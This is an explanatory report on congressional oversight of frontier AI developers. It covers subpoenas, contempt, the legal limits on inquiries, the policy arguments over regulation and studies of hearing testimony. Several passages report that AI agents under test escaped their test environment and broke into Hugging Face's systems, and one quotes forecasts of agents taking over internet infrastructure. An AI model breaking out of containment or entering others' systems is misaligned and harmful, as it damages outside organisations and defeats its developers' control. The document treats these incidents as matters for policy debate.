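# How Congress evaluates the risks of advanced AI, and the case for oversight

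## What a congressional committee can demand from an AI company

The United States Congress does much of its work through committees of House or Senate members, with each committee responsible for a subject such as commerce, intelligence or foreign affairs. Committees draft laws and conduct investigations, and since 2023 both have increasingly concerned artificial intelligence (AI), especially the few companies that train the most capable systems. Those companies hold much of the information legislators would need before regulating them, including test results and records of what went wrong. A committee can ask for this material and, as a last resort, compel a company to hand it over. Compelling a company can be slow and may not succeed, so Congress gets most of its information from people who agree to provide it.

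A *developer* is a company that trains AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. An *AI agent* is a model that takes many actions to carry out a task, using software tools and with little human direction. *Evaluations* are structured tests, run by developers and outside testers, of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, though definitions vary among bills in Congress.

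### Who controls a committee

A single committee can start an inquiry, while making a law takes both chambers and, unless Congress overrides a veto, the president's signature. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) defines oversight as the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies and programs, and adds that the same methods generally work for private companies.

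The party with a majority in a chamber chairs its committees. The chair schedules hearings, chooses most of the witnesses and decides when to increase the pressure. The senior member from the other party, the ranking member, has far less power. The journalist Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that minority members cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had hacked other organizations. Because they were in the minority, the House Democrats Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) could only urge the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings with the chief executives under oath.

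The minority has some leverage. In the House, it can call its own witnesses at a hearing if most of its members on the committee ask in writing before the hearing ends. Senators can delay other business until they get what they want. An unusual statute also lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, request information from federal agencies. The courts have not settled whether members can enforce these requests. Members could use the statute to find out what the Commerce Department knows about a developer, but not to request information from the developer itself.

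### The tools, from invitation to contempt

| Tool | Who can use it | What a company risks by refusing | Time to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation to testify | Chair, with some minority witnesses | Bad publicity, then perhaps a subpoena | Not enforceable |
| Letter | Any member | Publicity; a subpoena only if the chair wants the answer | Not enforceable |
| Briefing for members or staff | Any office can ask | The same | Not enforceable |
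| Sworn hearing | Chair | The same, unless a subpoena backs the request | Not enforceable without a subpoena |
| Question for the record (a written question after a hearing) | Members of the committee, including the minority | A gap in the printed record, then perhaps a subpoena | Not enforceable without a subpoena |
| Subpoena (a legal order to testify or produce documents) | Most House chairs alone; in the Senate, usually the chair with the ranking member's consent, or the committee by vote | Contempt proceedings or a lawsuit | Months to years |
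| Contempt of Congress | In practice, the full House or Senate | A fine and up to a year in jail | Weeks to an indictment if prosecutors are willing, and never if they are not |

The Congressional Research Service calls voluntary requests and staff contacts the "unseen but predominant components" of investigations. A company that ignores a letter breaks no law, but it may suffer in other ways. In *Corporate leaders should prepare for a new era of congressional scrutiny*, Siskel, McQuaid and Le (2026) warn that an inquiry can damage a company's reputation, drain its resources and prompt action by state regulators even if nobody proves misconduct. All three are lawyers who advise companies under investigation, so they have an interest in giving this warning, but it helps explain why companies answer requests they could legally ignore.

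A company that does answer must tell the truth. Under the federal false-statements law, knowingly lying in a committee's investigation can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The witness need not be under oath, and the law appears to cover interviews with committee staff as well as hearings. It is less clear whether it covers replies to members who wrote on their own initiative, because the law refers to inquiries under the authority of a committee or office of Congress. Perjury, the separate crime of lying under oath, has stricter conditions. Normally, at least two members of a House committee or one member of a Senate committee must be present when the witness speaks. Sworn depositions before staff count only if the committee has formal authority to take them. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute either crime, and a committee can only recommend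 prosecution.

A committee can question an executive under oath, but the oath does little if the witness does not remember. On December 1, 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, answered questions under oath before the leaders of two House committees (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), published that evening by Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says Huang had 27 days to prepare but did not know or recall how many AI chips Nvidia had sold to a customer called Megaspeed, how much revenue the sales had brought in, or why Nvidia had stopped them. That is one side's account, but The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With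 Lawmakers* (2026) also describes Huang as largely evasive. To prosecute a witness for answering "I don't know", the government would have to show that he did know. Sales records would have answered most of these questions better than any executive could, but a committee may need a subpoena to get them.

Most House committee chairs can issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can issue one without the ranking member's consent. Other Senate chairs who cannot get that consent generally have to win a committee vote. Many committees can also order depositions, which are private sworn interviews. House staff lawyers can conduct these without a member present, and the two parties get equal time for questions.

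A company that receives a congressional subpoena generally cannot ask a court to cancel it in advance, because the Constitution protects Congress's legislative work from such suits. To challenge the subpoena, the company has to refuse to comply, risk punishment, and raise its objections later as a defense. But if a committee subpoenas a third party, such as a bank or an accounting firm, for someone else's records, that person or company can sue to stop the third party from complying.

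### What happens after a refusal

Congress uses contempt to coerce a witness, punish one, or remove an obstruction (Garvey 2017, *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*). It usually uses criminal contempt. The committee reports the refusal, the full chamber votes, and the case goes to a US attorney, who is to seek an indictment under the procedure in *House Practice*, the House's guide to its own precedents. The Justice Department has long maintained that it may decline. When it is willing to prosecute, an indictment can come quickly. A House committee subpoenaed Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, in September 2021, and a grand jury indicted him that November. But convicting a witness doesn't necessarily get the committee the documents.

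A civil lawsuit is the better route for a committee that wants the information itself. If the judge upholds the subpoena, further defiance is contempt of court. A statute authorizes the Senate to bring these suits. The House has no such statute, and although it has won cases, the federal appeals court in Washington has never finally settled whether it can sue without one. The suits vary widely in how long they take. In 2016 the Senate authorized a suit against Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage, and a trial judge ruled within the year. The House's suit against Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, was already on appeal in 2019 and ended in a settlement in May 2021, after the Congress that issued the subpoena had ended. An AI company is more like Backpage than McGahn because it cannot claim to be protecting a president's confidential advice, but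 even a year is a long time in a field where developers release new models every few months.

Each chamber can also use an older power, *inherent contempt*, to have its own officers arrest a witness and hold them until they comply. Neither chamber appears to have used it since the 1930s.

The threat of contempt is often enough to make a witness hand over documents. During a House investigation of the White House Travel Office in the 1990s, disputed documents arrived on the day members were due to vote on contempt. But companies have also refused despite the threat. In 1971 Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, refused to give a House subcommittee unused footage from a documentary about the Pentagon, citing the First Amendment. The full committee voted 25 to 13 for contempt. The House then sent the matter back to the committee, partly because members feared the effect on the press.

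### The legal limits

The Constitution does not mention a power to investigate. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court derived one from Congress's power to legislate. The Senate was investigating why the attorney general had not prosecuted people involved in Teapot Dome, a scandal over bribes for oil leases, and had called his brother, a private citizen, to testify. A lower court blocked the demand because it thought the senators meant to put the attorney general on trial. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that Congress could legislate about how the Justice Department was run and that judges should presume this was the inquiry's real purpose.

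Lawyers call this requirement *legislative purpose*, and committees rarely fail to meet it. A committee does not have to state its purpose in advance or produce a bill, and judges do not examine members' motives. Congress is already considering bills on frontier AI, so a committee should have little trouble showing that a developer's safety tests are a proper subject of inquiry.

A committee's power to demand information has limits. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned a witness's conviction for contempt and held that Congress may not expose people's private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. If a witness objects that a question is irrelevant, the committee has to state what it is investigating and how the question bears on it. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a dispute over a president's personal financial records, the Court told judges to consider, among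 other things, whether the committee could get the information elsewhere and whether the subpoena was broader than necessary. The Congressional Research Service reads those extra checks as specific to presidents, so an AI company probably cannot rely on them. The Court also repeated that Congress may not use subpoenas to try anyone for wrongdoing, though a committee deciding what the law should require can ask a developer how an agent got out of its test environment.

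A company's lawyers may have more success with procedural objections. A committee can compel answers only on subjects its chamber has assigned to it, and it must follow its own rules. In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court reversed a contempt conviction because the committee had not properly considered the witness's request for a private session.

An executive may invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination and refuse to testify, but a company cannot use it to withhold its records. Committees also believe they can choose whether to respect attorney-client privilege, so a developer that investigates an incident through its lawyers cannot be sure the results will stay private. A remark in *Mazars* suggests that the Supreme Court might disagree, but the Court did not decide the point.

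Trade secrets have even less protection against congressional demands. The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal officials to reveal confidential business information, but nothing in its legislative history suggests that Congress meant it to apply to itself. Courts have also held that giving a document to a committee does not count as publishing it. In practice, a developer worried about its training methods has to negotiate with the committee, which may accept redactions or take testimony in closed session. Releasing confidential material from a closed session normally requires a majority vote. The committee may also issue a "friendly subpoena", which gives a willing company legal cover to hand over information it has promised others to keep secret. All of these arrangements are at the committee's discretion.

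### Where matters stand in December 2026

No binding federal statute governs the safety of frontier AI. The main bills were still proposals in early December 2026 (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*), and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, is voluntary. A committee that questions a developer about safety is therefore mostly asking what the rules should be.

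Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over the committees and the subpoena power on January 3, 2027. Trump can veto their bills but can't veto their investigations. Siskel and colleagues expect this to push Democrats to investigate, particularly companies, because the administration has signaled that it will resist requests made to it.

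The president's party will still control prosecutions. In *Democrats plan avalanche of subpoenas for Trump admin* (Gooding, 2026), a White House official makes the general point that the administration keeps all the powers of the federal government. So if a developer on good terms with the White House defies a subpoena, a civil suit looks safer for the committee than relying on prosecutors. But prosecutors generally have five years to bring a false-statements case, so a lie told to a committee in 2027 could still lead to charges under the next president.

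The incoming chairs' promises so far concern officials, chips and electricity more than how frontier models behave. Robert Garcia, who is in line to chair House Oversight, told potential targets to "lawyer up", as part of a round of Democratic warnings aimed mostly at the administration. Frank Pallone, the likely chair of House Energy and Commerce, wants guardrails on AI or else a halt to data center construction, Siegel (2026) reported in July in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. In the Senate, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim want answers about Nvidia's compliance with export controls. Several Republicans also have questions about Nvidia, so that inquiry may be the easiest to sustain.

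The signals are vaguer for developers. Siskel and colleagues think AI companies may face pressure over safety and the protection of children online. To predict where a committee will start, they advise looking at what its members have already asked, because the staff have done the groundwork and lawmakers are already reissuing months-old letters. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that points to the letters House Democrats sent them in August 2026 about the hacking incidents.

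## The arguments for and against government oversight of advanced AI

Companies that train AI already have reasons to be careful, because customers can leave and victims can sue. Supporters of government oversight argue that these pressures are too weak. They offer six different reasons, which support different remedies, from requiring companies to report accidents to letting the government block a model's release. A committee that accepts one of these reasons still has to decide which rules it justifies.

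### Harm to outsiders, and damage no company can pay for

An AI system can injure people who never bought it or agreed to its use. Companies tend to take less care to prevent harm to others than harm to themselves. If both are true, a developer will take less care than the people at risk would want, and someone outside the company should set a minimum standard of care.

There is little doubt that AI can hurt outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony from Chris Painter, president of the testing organization METR, that about 700 agents took part. It is less clear that developers can ignore the harm. An advocacy group has sued OpenAI in California over the break-in, asking the court to bar the company's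 agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The damage was small, and if courts can make developers pay for damage of that size, this argument for oversight supports clear liability and not much more.

Lawsuits give a company less reason to prevent harm when the damage would exceed everything it owns. In a hypothetical case, an AI company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year. A safety program costing $2 billion a year would halve the chance of an accident, saving society $5 billion a year in expected harm, for a net gain of $3 billion. But the company can lose no more than the $50 billion it is worth, so the program would cut its own expected loss only from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion a year. The company declines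 to spend $2 billion to save $0.25 billion.

Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. If the accident happens, the other $950 billion falls on the victims or on taxpayers. The Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren making the same complaint, that the public may be "left holding the bag". The result depends heavily on the numbers, though:

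| Change to the example | Yearly saving to the company | Yearly saving to society | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.25 billion | $5 billion | The company declines a program that society would want |
| The company is worth $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | The company pays for the program |
| The company can pay the full $1 trillion, but expects courts to make it pay only 30% of the time | $1.5 billion | $5 billion | The company declines a program that society would want |
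| The yearly chance of an accident is 0.1% | $0.025 billion | $0.5 billion | The company declines, and society is better off |
| The program costs $6 billion | $0.25 billion | $5 billion | The company declines, and society is better off |

A company worth more than $400 billion would pay for the program if it expected to bear the loss. Alphabet, which owns Google, is worth far more, so for the richest developers it is uncertain only whether a court would hold them responsible. The program is worth its cost to society only if the yearly chance of an accident is above 0.4%. The example also assumes that the owners care only about money and that no insurer charges them for the risk.

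Estimates of the damage advanced AI could do are guesses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), noted that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did little economic harm. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, equally bad at pursuing the goals its developer intended, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but damage on that scale would bankrupt many companies.

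### Secrecy, racing, irreversible harm and consent

Developers see their own test results and accidents before anyone else does, and customers can't judge a model's safety by using it. A developer therefore earns little by spending money on safety. This is an argument for requiring companies to disclose what they know.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their hacking incidents, but Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that discussed them on September 30, pointed out that many others may never become public. At the same hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, asked Congress to make companies disclose their incident logs. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo also wanted them to reveal how much of their computing power goes into research on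 keeping AI under control. If the risks turn out to be small, disclosure rules will have wasted some staff time, which is less than acting on any of the other five arguments would waste.

The racing argument for oversight is that competition pushes AI companies to move faster than they would if they could make a binding agreement to slow down. Safety work takes time, and a company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that release first. A rule that covers every company would let each of them do that work without falling behind the others.

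AI companies can adopt some safety measures despite competition. In September 2026, Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI said it would do the same. A coordinated slowdown is harder to arrange. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports slowing down but says that safety measures have significant costs, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). If the other companies made a pact without Meta, they would be exposed to a competitor that was not bound by it. Including every company might break antitrust law, which is why Anthropic's Dario Amodei says some kinds of coordination need the government's support.

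Some harm, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a system that people can no longer stop, cannot be repaired with money the way a power grid can. Courts act after the damage, and manufacturers usually make products safer by studying accidents, so neither offers much protection against an accident that society cannot recover from. Some precautions therefore have to be taken beforehand, even if the accident is unlikely. Which precautions are justified depends on how unlikely the accident is and whether the precaution works, because without those limits the argument would justify almost any restriction on almost any technology.

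The argument from consent would hold even if developers were perfectly careful. People should have a say in risks that others impose on them, and AI may change most people's work and safety. Executives answer to shareholders, so elected representatives should decide how much risk is acceptable. Amodei agrees that society "must have a say in how this technology is used". The argument does not settle what Congress should choose, however. Voters also elected President Trump, who ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes as leading the opposition to the calls for more oversight. Congress would satisfy the argument if it examined the evidence and decided to leave developers alone, but not if it never considered the question.

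### What regulation could get wrong

One argument against oversight is that regulators know too little. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that officials lack the scattered knowledge they would need to plan an economy well, and the same could be said of regulating AI. Amodei accepts much of this argument in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thinks detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore began by supporting laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft, with mandatory outside testing of the largest models and government authority to block dangerous ones.

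Disclosure can give a regulator information it lacks, but the regulator still has to decide where to set a technical standard. In the invented example, it would have to know that the $2 billion program actually halves the risk. Outside testers can help, though someone still has to decide what counts as a pass. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* suggests starting with safeguards that most people accept and strengthening them with experience. This assumes that Congress will return to the subject. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, doubted that Congress would get to AI at all when it had not managed to deal with election security or the budget. If Congress is slow to pass rules on AI, it will probably also be slow to repeal any that turn out to be bad.

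**Existing law is enough.** Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made points for both sides at the September 30 hearing. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him praising the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, for adapting old principles of liability to new situations. He thought that negligence law, product-liability law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices might already apply to AI developers. But some criminal laws require proof of intent, and that requirement is difficult to apply when an AI agent did the hacking. Ohm expected confusing case law unless Congress wrote a clearer statute. Existing law therefore covers more than its critics may suppose, but it applies mostly after the damage is done, and victims can't collect from a bankrupt company.

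**Rules entrench the biggest companies.** An audit that Google could easily afford could ruin a start-up. Large companies can also steer the agency that supervises them, which critics call *regulatory capture*. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the September 30 hearing, complained that AI executives "want to write all the regulations" and also want an antitrust exemption. Unlike Sacks, Hawley wants a law that makes developers liable for what their agents do.

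Amodei would limit compulsory testing to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. That would protect most start-ups but not stop large developers from influencing the tests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the evaluators are the weak point. Either they earn salaries like those at Anthropic, funded by people invested in the company, or they earn far less and eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron before Enron collapsed. Bank supervisors also work inside the companies they oversee, he notes, but the government requires banks to admit them. Karpf and Sacks both fear capture, which leads Karpf to want public enforcement and Sacks to prefer voluntary action.

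**Delay leads to more deaths and slower growth.** Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Adam Thierer, who testified at three House hearings in 2025 for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that heavy regulation would keep Americans from benefiting from AI. In the invented example, the safety program leaves society $3 billion a year better off, so a delay that cost the public more than that would cancel the gain.

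How much delay a rule causes depends on what it covers. Amodei wants slower development of the most capable models, but faster approval of the drugs that AI helps to discover. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, suggested in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that the AI industry measure success as airlines do, by whether flights arrive on time without a crash. Airlines became a mass business under strict safety rules, but they had decades to do it, and nobody knows how much of AI's benefit would remain if it developed at a similar pace.

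### Whether China would slow down

One objection to oversight is that a rule would slow American developers while Chinese developers carry on, and that falling behind China would be more dangerous than the accidents the rule would prevent.

Thierer made the case in April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that could compete with leading American ones. He told a House subcommittee that the United States could no longer take its lead for granted. He recommended, among other things, open-source AI, better access to foreign talent and a federal framework that would override or suspend state AI rules. In May he told another subcommittee that strict European rules and a growing number of state ones could together squeeze American firms. That month, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, described a choice between entrepreneurial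 freedom and command-and-control policy, as reported in The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*. He later said losing the AI race with China would be "catastrophic", as reported in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

By the hearing on September 30, 2026, senators also had the hacking incidents to consider. Scott said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but no pause, because China would not pause either. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was skeptical and, Liu reports, asked why China would let rogue AI agents run loose in its economy when it severely restricts the internet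 and social media.

Gallego has a point about how Beijing would treat AI agents at home, but censorship is weak evidence about the pace of development, because a government can police what its citizens do with AI and still race to build stronger models. Ernst may be right that China would ignore a one-sided American pause, but it might act differently under an agreement that bound both countries.

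In 2025 Mark Beall, of the advocacy group the AI Policy Network, told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that there were two races. One is an ordinary contest for commercial and military advantage, which Beall wanted the United States to win through deregulation, faster adoption and better protection of American technology. The other is a race to superintelligence, which he thought would endanger every country no matter who finished first. For that race he recommended preparing for narrow talks with China, and perhaps a treaty if each side could verify that the other was complying. His distinction answers the third step of the objection, because being second matters less if the winner also loses control of the technology. But the same chips, researchers and models are used in both races, so a committee that adopted the distinction would have to define the boundary between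 them.

Amodei warns that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than the American lead, in a passage quoted by Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Kokotajlo suggested that a slower American frontier would also slow China's progress, which would let democracies slow down more without falling behind. That is plausible to the extent that Chinese developers copy American advances.

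Amodei would begin with agreements that require each side to give up little, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be even harder. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Inspectors could count missiles, but it is much harder to tell from outside a data center what its computers are doing.

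These arguments apply to rules that slow development. Incident reports and outside audits slow a company somewhat, but hardly enough to decide a race, and Ernst's call for stronger safeguards suggests she might accept some such requirements.

### How much evidence is enough

In the invented example, the safety program was worth buying only if the yearly chance of disaster was above 0.4%. Nobody can measure the real chance nearly that precisely. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in AI may catch them unprepared.

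Bommasani, Arora, Chayes and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, proposed that governments use policy to produce the missing evidence. Governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had already warned that demands for evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. Tobacco companies called for more research long after the dangers of smoking were clear. AI companies control much of the evidence about their own products, so waiting for proof can reward secrecy. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both favor rules that make more information public. The remaining dispute is over how to handle a danger that may give little warning,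 such as loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) question the urgency of oversight. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new technology slowly even when inventors move fast. That would leave time to learn from smaller accidents. They consider estimates of the chance of catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy, and they oppose confining advanced AI to a few licensed companies, which could concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They would rather collect better evidence and make society more resilient, for instance by improving computer security.

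AI capabilities have advanced very quickly since they wrote, but their argument rests on the speed of adoption, not invention. The Hugging Face incident is a harder problem for their argument because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, so the harm didn't depend on anyone outside the company adopting them. Other testimony from September 30 supports the case for resilience. Liu reports that Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told senators how an attacker had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI quickly tried thousands of passwords, but none worked because the utility had replaced its default ones.

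Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that disaster has no fixed probability, because the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. If so, a committee needs to know how much a particular rule would reduce the danger, as well as how large the danger is. The 2026 incidents show that a developer can fail to contain its own agents, but not that a catastrophe is likely or that any given rule would prevent one.

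Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press that Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment". Waiting that long is tolerable if smaller accidents come before serious ones, but it is a poor way to deal with a danger whose first serious accident might do permanent harm.

### Whether to trust developers who ask for rules

In September 2026 the companies themselves asked for regulation. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes OpenAI's request for mandatory rules based on what models can do, including evaluations before release. On September 12, Amodei published his essay on slowing down. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Altman, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its general direction. Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common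 safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and agreements with authoritarian governments.

OpenAI now wants AI systems to be evaluated before release, among other measures, but Altman sounded very different in May 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness* quotes him asking senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a summary according to which Altman said it would be "disastrous" for the industry if the government required developers to vet their systems before release.

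The change may well be sincere, because models had become far more capable and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Some of the commitments also cost money. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and both companies agreed to admit outside evaluators before any law required it. OpenAI has since backed a measure that would require independent safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

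There are also reasons to suspect AI companies' motives. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares while warning about the dangers of a commercial race. Stan (2026) writes in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC (a political group that can spend without limit) that wants federal law to override state AI laws. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI also supported bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself. Berkowitz adds that putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

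An executive's warning that his own product may cause a disaster deserves some credit, because it invites regulation and can frighten customers, although it also advertises the product's power. His proposed remedy deserves more suspicion, because he can be right about the danger and still choose a remedy that suits his company. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says but still doesn't want him designing the rules.

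Trump called the companies' September 29 commitments to the White House "morally binding". Altman declined to appear at Hawley's hearing the next day. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. At the hearing, Kim said Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments and had to make sure they were "not just empty declarations".

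## Who informs committees about AI, and what studies of hearings show

Members of Congress have to learn how AI works and what can go wrong before they can write binding rules for it, and few of them have any technical training. In public they learn mostly from witnesses at hearings, but they also hear privately from lobbyists, their own staff and Congress's research agencies. Only hearings leave a full transcript, so researchers know far more about them than about the private conversations.

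### How a committee picks its witnesses

Committee staff look for possible witnesses, and other members of the majority suggest names, before the chair decides whom to invite. The chair can invite any number of witnesses, and most people are eager to accept. Some chairs want a range of opinion, while others want a single opinion repeated. Members can question only the witnesses who attend, so the chair's choices determine much of what they learn from the hearing.

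For *How Are Politicians Informed* (2022), Ban, Park and You compiled records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, and sorted them by employer into 18 types. Federal officials made up 25% of the witnesses. Corporations supplied about 9%, trade associations 6%, and think tanks and universities together 8%. By the end of the period, the number of witnesses had fallen to about a fifth of its late-1970s peak, although the records for the last two years were incomplete.

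The choice of witnesses matters because they offer different kinds of information. Political scientists use the term *analytical information* for statements about a policy that someone could prove false, such as "This test catches nine dangerous models in ten." A story about a witness's own experience would not qualify. Ban and colleagues estimated how much analytical information each witness provided by calculating the share of the witness's words in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 that were associated with reasoning and fact-finding. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and representatives of religious groups scored lowest.

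The gap is modest. In an average testimony of 1,923 words, an official would use about 32 more of these keywords than a private citizen. The method also measures vocabulary rather than accuracy, so an executive who described a safety test in technical language but left out the worst result would score well.

Committees look for experts mainly before they have a bill to consider. Officials, researchers and corporations made up a larger share of the witnesses at House hearings with no bill attached. When a committee was considering a particular bill, it called more witnesses from a wider variety of groups, and the share from labor unions, trade associations and membership groups rose. These witnesses can tell members who will support the bill and who will fight it. This order is awkward for AI legislation, because the details that most need expert review, such as which models a rule covers,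 often don't exist until someone has drafted the bill.

In a later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You report that witnesses gave more analytical testimony when more members attended and spoke, and less when the committee was more polarized. They also give an example of testimony contributing to an AI proposal. At a hearing in September 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said he could tie parts of his legislative framework to specific comments by OpenAI's Sam Altman and other witnesses. He was thanking his witnesses, so he may have been flattering them, but the remark suggests that an early invitation to testify can be very valuable to a company.

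### Speeches in place of questions

A member usually gets five minutes with the witnesses and can use it to ask for information or make a speech. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand*, Park (2021) measured grandstanding, defined to include praising or denouncing a person or institution, taking a position on a policy, and asking questions meant to embarrass a witness.

Park trained 169 online workers to read two short passages from House hearings and pick the one that was more of a speech. In one practice pair, a member praised a program as "extraordinarily important" and then asked why an official wanted to cut it by almost 40%, while another member asked how to keep military medical staff trained and ready. The correct choice was the first passage, even though both members asked a question. Statistical models trained on thousands of such comparisons then scored about a million statements from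 12,820 hearings held between 1997 and 2016. On 300 passages Park had set aside, the models' scores correlated at 0.70 with the workers' judgments, which is good enough to compare groups of members but not to judge a single remark.

The same member grandstands more in the minority than in the majority. The difference was 0.6 points on a 100-point scale when the president's party did not control the House and 1.3 points when it did, compared with a standard deviation of 4.3. Chairs grandstand much less than other members. Park argues that members with little power to pass laws make speeches to please their supporters instead. Committees on foreign affairs and national security also had more grandstanding, perhaps because the president dominates those subjects. One of these, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has been questioning Nvidia about chips and China. Park's score rates statements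 relative to each other, so it can't be used to work out what share of a hearing goes to speeches.

Voters seem to reward grandstanding. Park (2023) tested this in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Members who grandstanded more than they had in the previous Congress tended to gain vote share, according to an early account of the research in Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021). A chair who asks colleagues to stick to factual questions is therefore asking them to give up a likely electoral advantage.

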